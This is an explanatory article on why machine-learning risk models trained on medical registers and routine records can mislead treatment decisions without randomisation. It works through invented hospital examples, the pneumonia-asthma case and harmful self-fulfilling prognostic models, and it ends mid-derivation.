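# Machine-learning models on medical registers and routine clinical data: what can go wrong without randomisation

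## Registers, routine records and what randomisation adds

Machine-learning models in medicine are computer programs that learn from past patients to estimate something about new ones, such as the chance of a stroke within ten years or of death in hospital. Researchers train many of them on data that health services already hold. Some come from registers (registries in American usage), which are systematic records of everyone with a given disease, treatment or place of residence. The rest are routine clinical data, meaning the electronic health records and insurance claims that staff enter during care or billing. Doctors treated the patients who seemed to need it, and patients turned up or stayed away for their own reasons, whereas researchers in a randomised trial assign treatments by chance. A model can reproduce the patterns in register and routine data very accurately and still lead a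 doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

### What the records contain

The five Nordic countries, with about 27 million inhabitants, keep population-wide registers of births, hospital contacts, cancers, dispensed prescriptions and causes of death. Denmark alone has more than 200 registers and databases, according to *Nordic Health Registry-Based Research* (Laugesen, Ludvigsson and colleagues, 2021). Every resident has a personal identity number, which governments introduced to control tax payments. Researchers can use it to link a person's entries across registers over a lifetime. Follow-up is virtually complete, and the date when observation of each person ends is known exactly.

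Cancer registers were founded mainly for research, but most of these registers exist for surveillance, planning and reimbursement, and their contents reflect that. Hospital registers capture nearly all heart attacks and hip fractures, because these need hospital treatment, but miss much of the hypertension, type 2 diabetes and asthma that general practitioners treat. Smoking, alcohol use, body mass index and disease severity are mostly absent. Many prescription registers record which drug a pharmacy dispensed but not why a doctor prescribed it.

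Insurance claims have similar gaps. Pfaffenlehner, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological challenges using routine clinical care data for real-world evidence*, point out that an insurer does not need a patient's body mass index to pay a bill, though it may matter a great deal to a study of lung disease. Electronic health records are richer, typically including medical history, laboratory results, images, medications, treatment plans and doctors' notes. *Evaluation of the completeness of a medical record dataset* traces their spread in the United States to a federal incentive programme introduced in 2011. But coding habits and coverage change over the years, so the same entry may mean different things in 2012 and 2025.

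Registers and routine records attract machine-learning researchers because the data already exist, are plentiful, and cover patients whom trials exclude. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Comet on the records of 118 million patients from Cosmos, a pooled database run by the American software company Epic with the health systems that use its products. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures and the passage of time, and trained Comet to predict the next code. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, Comet simulates many possible futures and calculates the share in which the event occurs. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models that the team had trained separately for each task. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, the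 database now covers 310 million patients and 2,334 hospitals, and the model is called Curiosity.

### Three questions

A doctor who looks at a predicted risk may want to know what will happen to the patient if care goes on as usual, or what would happen with and without a particular treatment. A hospital that is thinking of buying the model wants to know whether patients fare better when doctors use it.

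van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the answer to the question about usual care a risk "under current care". It holds only as long as doctors keep treating such patients the way they treated the patients in the training data. The risks with and without a stated treatment they call potential risks, and the difference between the two is the effect of the treatment. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, draw the same line between prediction and what they call counterfactual prediction, meaning prediction of how things would be if the world had been different. One of their examples is heart failure. A previous hospital stay is a useful predictor of death, yet nobody proposes to save lives by no longer admitting patients.

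Comet was built to forecast what happens to patients under current care. Waxler and colleagues explicitly leave questions such as "What if metformin [a diabetes drug] were initiated today?" to future work.

Whether using a model helps patients depends on doctors as much as on the model, because they may ignore it or follow it where they should not. The most direct test is a cluster randomised trial, which van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues recommend in *From algorithms to action* (2022). Researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get access to the model, then compare patient outcomes between the groups with and without access. Such a trial measures the average effect of access to the model on outcomes. It does not directly check the predicted risk under each treatment, because doctors in each group still choose whom to treat.

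*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that prediction and treatment-effect estimation also differ mathematically. Training a predictor means finding the function f that minimises the average error between an outcome Y and the prediction f(X), where X is the patient's recorded characteristics. Estimating a treatment effect means finding the average of Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and one of those two outcomes is always missing for any single patient.

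### Potential outcomes and a worked example

A patient's potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), are what would happen to that patient with and without the treatment, whichever the patient actually receives. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* illustrates the idea with stroke patients who may be collected by either a standard ambulance or a mobile stroke unit. For a patient who travelled in the standard ambulance, the outcome with that ambulance is observed and the outcome with the stroke unit is missing. To estimate a treatment effect, researchers have to infer the missing outcomes from other patients, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether those patients are comparable.

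Without randomisation, treated and untreated patients may differ in how ill they are. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 severely ill patients and 1,000 mildly ill ones, and its doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
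| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate by ten percentage points among severe patients and five among mild ones. Yet in the bottom row, treated patients die more often than untreated ones, 25% against 16%. If the hospital treated all 2,000 patients, 300 severe and 50 mild patients would die, or 17.5%. If it treated no one, 400 severe and 100 mild patients would die, or 25%. Treating everyone would therefore prevent 7.5 deaths per hundred patients, although in the crude comparison the treatment appears to cause nine more.

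The gap arises because severely ill patients were more likely to be treated. Had the 1,000 treated patients gone without treatment, 340 of them (34%) would have died (40% of 800 plus 10% of 200). Among the patients who did go without, 16% died. The treated group's expected death rate was therefore 18 points higher to begin with, and treatment lowered it by nine points, leaving a nine-point excess. Epidemiologists call this mixing of effects confounding. It occurs when a factor, here severity, influences both who gets the treatment and how patients fare. When it occurs because doctors treat the patients who seem to need it, epidemiologists call it confounding by indication.

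The same thing happens with real models. PREDICT, which was built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and includes use of blood pressure drugs as a predictor. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes these drugs, and the model estimated her risk at 15%. When they changed only the drug entry to "no", the estimate fell to 11%. This difference is not a reason to stop her tablets. It more likely arises because people on these drugs more often had a history of hypertension, which raises the risk by itself and which PREDICT leaves out.

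### What randomisation does

Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the treatment in the invented hospital. Each group then has about 500 severe and 500 mild patients. In the treated group, 150 severe and 25 mild patients die, a death rate of 17.5%. In the untreated group, 200 severe and 50 mild patients die, a rate of 25%. Comparing the two death rates now gives the right answer without anyone having to measure severity.

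When a coin toss decides who gets treated, the decision cannot depend on severity, smoking or a gene that nobody has discovered yet. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the trial grows, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. Hernán and colleagues regard randomisation as the best way to reduce the need for causal knowledge, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect of assigning a treatment even when researchers understand little about the disease.

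Randomised trials often admit a narrow range of patients and are too small to show who benefits most, and patients drop out or stop taking their tablets. These are good reasons to learn from registers as well, but patients in registers were not assigned to treatments at random.

### When severity is not in the data

A Nordic hospital register in effect omits the severity column, leaving only the bottom row, which shows 250 deaths among 1,000 treated patients and 160 among 1,000 untreated patients. Suppose doctors at a second hospital assign the treatment by coin toss, and it raises the death rate from 16% to 25%. That hospital's records would contain the same row. Any algorithm, however sophisticated, returns the same result when given the same data, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two hospitals, and the data can't be used to tell which.

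Adding patients makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its error. With 2,000 patients, the nine-point excess has a 95% confidence interval, the usual allowance for chance, of roughly 5.5 to 12.5 points. With two million patients in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 8.9 and 9.1 points, but in the first hospital the estimate is still 16.5 points from the true value.

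The data set very wide limits on the treatment's effect. Half the patients were treated, and 25% of those treated died. If the other half had also been treated, anywhere from none to all of them might have died, so the death rate with everyone treated lies between 12.5% and 62.5%. The same reasoning puts the death rate with no one treated between 8% and 58%. Treating everyone rather than no one could therefore result in anything from 45.5 fewer deaths per hundred patients to 54.5 more.

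A real record has thousands of other variables, and some of them will indicate severity. Laugesen and colleagues suggest using the number of hospital contacts as a substitute. This can help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose the invented record contains a flag that marks 80% of the severe patients and, wrongly, 20% of the mild ones. Comparing treated with untreated patients separately among the flagged and the unflagged, then averaging the two results, reduces the apparent harm from 9 points to about 4.6, but the direction of the result is still wrong.

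### The conditions for a causal reading

Once the table includes severity again, the right answer is easy to recover by comparing patients of the same severity within each row, then averaging over all the patients. This works because the example satisfies three conditions.

Exchangeability means that the treated and untreated groups would have fared the same, on average, had both received the same care. It fails in the hospital as a whole because, without treatment, 34% of the treated group and 16% of the untreated group would have died. It holds among severe patients, where both rates would have been 40%. Registers can offer at most this exchangeability within groups, called conditional exchangeability or "no unmeasured confounding".

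Overlap (or positivity) requires that every type of patient had some chance of receiving each option. If doctors had treated all the severe patients, the data would not contain the 40% figure. An algorithm would still produce a number for untreated severe patients by extrapolating from the mild ones.

Consistency requires "treated" to refer to a specific treatment. If patients who completed a course and patients who stopped after one dose have the same code in the record, the 30% death rate is an average over different treatments and does not correspond to any one treatment a doctor could prescribe.

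A researcher can partly check overlap by counting patients in each cell, but statistics cannot fully test assumptions such as exchangeability. These typically need support from theory and outside evidence, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, properly run trials typically satisfy all three conditions. Without random assignment, researchers have to argue that the conditions hold. One way to organise the argument is target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to imitate and design the analysis to match it.

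Feeding every available variable into the model does not replace that argument. Hernán and colleagues give the example of estimating the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so an algorithm that selects variables by association will pick it. But smoking lowers birthweight, and among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. An analyst who adjusts for birthweight may therefore conclude that smoking protects small babies.

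### Selection and colliders

Selection bias is error that arises because the people in the data differ systematically from those on whom doctors will use the model, or because entry into the data depends on the variables under study. *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach* illustrates the first, simpler form. This Swiss project trained models to recognise diseases from insurance claims, but diagnosis codes existed only for people who had been in hospital. The models therefore learned from patients who were probably sicker than the people the models were meant for.

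The less obvious form involves a collider, a variable that two others both cause. Restricting the data by a collider creates an association between its causes even where none existed. A disease register does this because it contains only people with the disease. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people with obesity and 50 of 1,000 people without it carry a gene that always leads to heart disease, and that among the rest, 20% of those with obesity and 2% of those without develop heart disease. A heart disease register would then hold 240 people with obesity, of whom 21% carry the gene, and 69 without, of whom 72% do. In the register, people without obesity are much more likely to carry the gene, though in the population it is equally common in both groups.

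Something like this may explain the "obesity paradox", the finding in several models of heart patients that those with obesity die less often. Van Geloven and colleagues warn against reading it as advice to gain weight.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually judge a model by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Comet's largest version reached 0.93 for predicting a diagnosis of chronic heart failure within a year of a change in cholesterol treatment. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Waxler and colleagues checked it by sorting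 patients into groups with similar predictions and plotting each group's average prediction against the share who had the event. If the points lie on the diagonal, then about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, have the event.

Both measures compare predictions with outcomes that occurred. Neither uses the outcome a patient would have had under the other treatment, and confounding biases estimates of that outcome. In both invented hospitals, a model that uses only whether a patient received treatment will predict 25% for the treated and 16% for the untreated. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.57 in both, although the treatment saves lives in one hospital and kills in the other. A higher AUC would not show that the model has the treatment effect right, since a model can rank patients well by age or laboratory results and still mistake a harmful treatment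 for a helpful one, or the reverse.

External validation, or testing a model on patients from places or times other than those used to build it, is a harder test. It can expose a model that has learned patterns specific to one hospital. But if doctors elsewhere also treat severe patients first, the same confounding is present and the model passes. If they treat half of the patients at each level of severity, 17.5% of treated and 25% of untreated patients die, and the model fails badly. The researcher would then have opposite results from two hospitals, and would need to find out how doctors at each chose whom to treat before knowing which result to trust.

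## Pneumonia, asthma and the effect of past treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers on the Cost-Effective Health Care project in Pittsburgh tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*). The models would estimate each patient's chance of dying. Doctors would then admit the patients at high risk and send the others home, which would save money and spare those sent home the dangers of a hospital stay.

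*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a team built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate were neural networks, which pass a patient's data through layers of adjustable calculations. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each characteristic. The team also tried a less accurate program that produced readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than those without.

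The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them alive. Penalising the program more heavily for missed deaths would not have helped, because patients saved by intensive care appear in the data as survivors.

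The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by deleting the variable or retraining without these patients, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have rated pregnancy as protective, and nobody would have noticed. Logistic regression had the asthma problem too, but its weights were visible and easy to change. The team chose it and never used the networks to guide patient care, so the harm remained hypothetical.

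Intensive care may not fully explain the low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later analysed cannot confirm that explanation, because none of its 46 features describes treatment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, suggests that people with asthma also reach care sooner. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, sepsis patients with stable asthma died at about two-thirds the rate of those without asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). These patients were all critically ill, so access to intensive care can't easily account for the difference. But if doctors move people with asthma to intensive care at an earlier stage of illness, those patients will look healthier than the others there, which is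 a form of selection bias. Under any of these explanations, a low death rate among patients treated in hospital is poor evidence of the risk they would face at home.

### What an additive model reveals

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has the form

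log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk of death. Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to the data that shows how much a single feature, such as age or temperature, adds to the log-odds. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. With 46 features and ten pairs, the model has 56 terms, and a doctor can view each as a graph or heat map. In a neural network, the contribution of asthma can depend on all the other inputs, so no single graph shows it.

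The additive model was accurate as well as open to inspection. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of these effects from the same pneumonia data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. The odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, a 20% reduction in the odds lowers the risk to 8.9%.

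The graphs also showed oddities in the records. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The records contained no values between 40 and 120, the range that includes most people's heart rates.

A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can delete it or redraw it. Deleting a term does not bias the average prediction, because each term is centred to average zero across the training patients. Deleting the asthma term raises the example patient's predicted risk from 8.9% back to 10.9%, while redrawing it to add 0.5 to the log-odds would make the risk 16.7%. The 10.9% is the risk of similar patients without asthma, under whatever care they received, and the 16.7% is the doctor's guess, so neither estimates what would happen to this patient at home.

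No other edit could make the model predict risk without hospital care either, because, as van Geloven and colleagues point out, it was built on patients in hospital. The overlap condition therefore fails for everyone in the data, with or without asthma. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted medical knowledge, but the low risk predicted for a healthy 30-year-old was also a risk with hospital care.

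Inspecting a model therefore reveals only the errors that look wrong. In the previous section's invented hospital, where doctors treated mainly the severe patients, a model that ignores treatment predicts a 32% risk of death for severe patients and 9% for mild ones. These predictions would seem reasonable to a doctor, but the risks without treatment are 40% and 10%. The model therefore understates the risk most for the severe patients, who most need treatment.

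### Three common ways of handling treatment

The pneumonia models did not account for treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues compare this with two other common approaches: including treatment as a predictor and restricting the data to only treated or only untreated patients.

A model that does not account for treatment estimates risk under current care. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins, estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers did not account for some people in the data starting statins during those ten years. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar patients later took the drug, and such a score is a poor reason not to offer it. A high score also does not show that more treatment would help. If doctors had acted on the pneumonia models, the predictions for patients with asthma would have turned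 out too optimistic. A model can also harm patients while its predictions stay accurate, as an example from radiotherapy shows.

When a model includes treatment as a predictor, a doctor can compare predictions with and without it, but confounding can distort the difference, as it did in New Zealand's PREDICT model. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, report that the weight for blood pressure drugs is often in the wrong direction, as though the drugs caused heart disease.

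Adding predictors can also make a model more misleading if some of them are consequences of the treatment or habit in question. A British model of deaths from COVID-19, fitted to the records of more than 17 million adults, gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. The model included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same lung diseases and left out part of the harm that smoking does. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

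Dropping treated patients to learn what happens without treatment leaves mostly patients whom doctors judged well enough to go without it. In the invented hospital, if the records lack severity, the model then predicts a 16% risk for everybody, when the true average without treatment is 25%.

Some researchers also drop people who start treatment during follow-up, which biases the results in the other direction. Someone who dies in the first month has little time to start a drug and so stays in the data, whereas many who live longer start it and are dropped. The estimated risk without the drug is then too high.

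Including only treated patients causes the opposite problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received it, so they left out those whom doctors had judged too ill or too well for it. Yet the stated main aim of 11 of the studies was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Who received treatment also matters in organ allocation, where the UK's score for donor livers produced an anomaly for patients with cancer.

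### Prediction under a stated treatment

The alternative is to decide first which treatment the prediction should assume. The target is then E[Y(a) | X], the average outcome among patients with characteristics X if all of them received treatment a. For the pneumonia project, a could be "antibiotics at home", X the findings on arrival, and Y death within 30 days. The patients should be those who could realistically be treated either at home or in hospital when the doctor has to choose.

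Estimating this from records alone requires exchangeability, overlap and consistency, as set out earlier. Researchers can adjust for a detailed measure of severity to remove confounding and still build a tool that asks the doctor only for age and a few test results. But no method can supply outcomes for a kind of care that the records hardly contain. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of newer models that simulate a patient's course over time, warns that evaluations on past data can fail catastrophically when models extrapolate beyond the treatments in those data.

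Another approach is to take the relative effect of treatment from randomised trials and use the register only for the baseline risk. PREDICT Breast, an online tool for women with early breast cancer (unrelated to New Zealand's PREDICT), does this. Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah built version 3 from 35,474 cases in an English cancer register (*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms of radiotherapy*, 2024). They estimated the influence of age, tumour size, grade and other factors from the register, but fixed the treatment effects at values from pooled trials, as what statisticians call offsets. The log hazard ratios for death from breast cancer are −0.386 for hormone therapy, −0.248 for chemotherapy and −0.180 for radiotherapy. This means that hormone therapy multiplies the rate of death from breast cancer at any given moment by e^−0.386, or 0.68, and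 chemotherapy multiplies it by 0.78.

*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model* (Candido dos Reis, Wishart and colleagues, 2017) gives the risk formula for the previous version of the model. If r is the risk without treatment and HR is the hazard ratio, the formula implies that the risk with treatment is 1 − (1 − r)^HR, ignoring deaths from other causes. The table applies this to two hypothetical women with hormone-sensitive tumours, whose ten-year risks without drug treatment are 20% and 30%.

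| Ten-year risk of death from breast cancer | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| No drug treatment | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Hormone therapy | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Hormone therapy and chemotherapy | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Reduction from adding chemotherapy | 2.9 points | 4.3 points |

Doctors at the Cambridge Breast Unit usually advise against chemotherapy if it would lower the ten-year risk by less than three percentage points, and recommend it if the reduction would be more than five. Between three and five, the decision depends more on the woman's preferences. The first woman would probably not have chemotherapy and the second would have a choice to make, although the relative effect is the same for both.

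The baseline therefore matters as much as the trial result. Version 2.2 of PREDICT Breast was built on data from women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and because survival has improved since, it predicted too many deaths. Grootes and colleagues applied versions 2.2 and 3 to women in the West Midlands. Version 2.2 put 10,053 of them at medium or high risk, and version 3 moved 38% of these to low risk, a level at which doctors would usually not advise chemotherapy.

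Suppose the invented hospital's records lack severity, but a trial has found that treatment multiplies the risk of death by 0.7 (from 25% to 17.5%). If r is the risk without treatment, we would expect 1,000r deaths among the 1,000 untreated patients and 700r among the 1,000 treated patients. There were 410 deaths, so r is 410/1,700, or 24.1%, and the risk with treatment is 16.9%. Both figures are close to the truth, whereas the raw records gave 16% without treatment and 25% with it. The estimates are not exact, because severe patients are still unevenly spread between the two groups, and they do not give separate risks for severe and mild patients.

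But this better model would look worse in an ordinary test, because it predicts a 16.9% risk of death for treated patients, and 25% of them died. Sperrin and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the records of four million people in the UK. A model that fixed the effects of risk factors such as blood pressure at their causal values had an average gap of 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risks. They reduced the gap to 0.1 points by using an ordinary predictive model for the risk at the first visit and a causal model only for later changes in treatment or risk factors.

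They also found that offsets can count a benefit twice. Suppose a patient starts a blood pressure drug and her systolic pressure falls from 140 to 130. At the next visit, a model with an offset lowers her predicted risk once for taking the drug and again for the lower pressure, even though the drug reduces her risk by lowering her pressure. One remedy is to keep using her blood pressure from before she started the drug.

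Borrowed treatment effects must also fit the patients and the model. The English register does not record which chemotherapy a woman received, so Grootes and colleagues assumed one standard type for all, and five years of hormone therapy. The relative effect should come from an analysis that adjusts for the same characteristics as the model, even when there is no confounding. Suppose a treatment halves the odds of death in two equally large groups whose untreated risks are 10% and 50%. The risks fall to 5.3% and 33.3%, and the average falls from 30% to 19.3%. The odds calculated from those averages fall by only 44%. A developer who used that figure would understate the benefit in both groups.

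Version 3 predicted the number of breast cancer deaths in other English registers to within 10%. But good calibration does not show that the treatment effects it took from trials are right, and the evidence for those effects still comes from the trials.

### Treatment thresholds in risk curves

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the problem seen with asthma may be useful, because the distortions that past treatment causes in risk curves may show where doctors treat too late. Many guidelines recommend treatment when a test result crosses a round number. If doctors follow such a threshold strictly and the treatment works, risk should rise as results approach the threshold and drop abruptly beyond it. If they follow it loosely, the curve has a hump instead of an abrupt drop. The team reproduced both shapes in simulations, then wrote statistical tests to find them in additive models. One test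 compares a jump in the curve with a straight line through the same region, and the other detects places where a rising curve turns downwards.

Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records that one hospital system collected over three decades. In all three, the risk of death rose with blood sodium above the healthy range but fell beyond 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the latest version, doctors were more likely to give water and electrolytes at the higher levels. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. Risk peaked at about 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, a cut-off in two widely used severity scores, and declined at higher levels, where continuous dialysis was more common. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients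 with lower creatinine might benefit from the same care.

A model trained on these records would rate some of the sickest patients as fairly safe. The curves are therefore a useful warning to its developers, but weaker evidence for changing treatment. A sharp jump in a curve is more persuasive than a hump, because patients just above and just below a threshold should be much alike. Even so, doctors may change several things at once when a patient crosses it. Patients at different points along a hump may differ in other ways. Those with very high creatinine could have long-standing kidney failure but be otherwise stable, while those with a moderate level could have several organs suddenly failing. Frail patients also tend to have less creatinine, because muscle produces it.

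Even if dialysis does explain the fall in risk, it does not have the same effect on patients with lower creatinine as on those with very high creatinine. Patients with lower levels have less to gain if their kidneys would recover anyway, and they would face the same complications. Finding out whether earlier dialysis helps them would require a trial, or records in which doctors gave it to some of these patients and not others for reasons the researchers can account for.

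## A radiotherapy model that is accurate and harmful

If hospitals had sent home the pneumonia patients with asthma, more of them would have died than the models predicted, and the next accuracy check might have exposed the mistake. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful model can pass such a check, and even score better than it did before it was put into use.

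Their example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, which doctors offer to patients they cannot cure. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised against overusing it. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, for whom it considers the side effects justifiable. Its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now treating the wrong patients.

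As an invented example, suppose that half of 1,000 patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Among patients with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with radiotherapy and 68% without it. Among those with fast tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The centre used to give every patient radiotherapy.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | Overall survival | AUC |
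|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (old policy) | 350 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only (new policy) | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Fast tumours only | 340 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 59% | 0.59 |

Under the new policy, 100 fewer patients survive, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. When a model gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of patients who died who had the lower one. Under the old policy, 350 of the 600 survivors had slow tumours (58%) and 250 of the 400 patients who died had fast ones (62.5%), which gives 0.60. Under the new policy, both shares are 350 out of 500 (70%). Patients with fast tumours were already more likely to die, and withdrawing their treatment increased that difference, so the model distinguishes survivors from patients who died more accurately.

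The model's predictions of 70% and 50% were exactly right for patients who receive radiotherapy. To choose whom to leave untreated, the centre also needed to know survival without radiotherapy, but its records contained no untreated patients. The overlap condition therefore failed, and reanalysing the same records could not have revealed the harm. If the centre had known survival without radiotherapy, it could have treated only the fast tumours. That would have used the same amount of radiotherapy as the new policy, with 10 fewer survivors than under the old policy instead of 100 fewer.

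The example is simplified. The evidence that fast-growing tumours respond better comes from a 1966 paper, and palliative radiotherapy is mainly meant to relieve symptoms, which six-month survival does not measure. But doctors do sometimes hold back treatment because of a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile.

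### Definitions and the main result

The formal argument concerns patients who differ in one recorded yes-or-no feature x, here fast or slow growth. The model predicts the chance f(x) of an outcome such as survival.

- A policy informed by the model treats a patient if f(x) is above a chosen threshold λ, and otherwise does not. At the cancer centre, λ could be 60%.
- A model with its threshold is self-fulfilling if its AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one.
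- A model is harmful if at least one group of patients has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one.

This meaning of "self-fulfilling" differs from the everyday one. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 30% did. The new policy did, however, reinforce the ranking of the two groups. A model that helps patients can also be self-fulfilling. So can one that changes nothing, because its AUC stays the same.

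The main result is that some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. It assumes that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that they now follow the threshold and treat only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat the group with the better predicted survival, and the treatment doesn't lower survival in either group, the AUC can't fall, so the model is self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that no longer gets it.

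These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so a high AUC in external validation does not guarantee safety. The harm also does not require fast tumours to respond better to radiotherapy. If radiotherapy added 20 percentage points to survival in both groups, withdrawing it from patients with fast tumours would do the same damage and raise the AUC by the same amount. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, some with AUC increases of more than 0.1.

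Because treatment changes for only one group, the change in AUC reveals whether that group's outcomes improved or worsened.

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Good prognosis only | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Good prognosis only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Poor prognosis only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Poor prognosis only | Harm | Benefit |

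The cancer centre is in the top row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out whether a model did harm after a hospital introduced it without a proper evaluation.

### Helpful models that look worse

Preventive treatment usually belongs in the bottom row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns staff when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose that the model flags half of the patients, that 30% of these and 10% of the others would have developed low blood pressure under previous care, and that the early treatment halves the risk.

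Among 1,000 patients, the number of cases falls from 200 to 125. But the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and the model predicts twice as many cases among flagged patients as occur. A hospital that required an AUC of at least 0.6 would switch off a model that prevents 75 cases per 1,000 patients. Doctors who act on predictions change the practice on which the predictions were based, which Van Geloven and colleagues call the prediction paradox.

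### What calibration reveals

A calibration check would have exposed the change at the cancer centre, where the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% survived. It would also have flagged the sepsis model. The check in effect compares current patients with similar earlier ones, so the direction of the error is informative. The centre had fewer survivors than predicted, and the ward had fewer sepsis cases. But staff used to treating miscalibration as a fault in the model would probably conclude that the first model overestimated survival and the second overestimated the risk of sepsis, and correct both.

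Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. Let μ₀(x) and μ_f(x) be survival in group x under the old and new policies. Let π₀(x) and π_f(x) equal 1 if the policy treats the group and 0 if not, and let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be survival with and without treatment. Then

μ_f(x) − μ₀(x) = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (p₁(x) − p₀(x))

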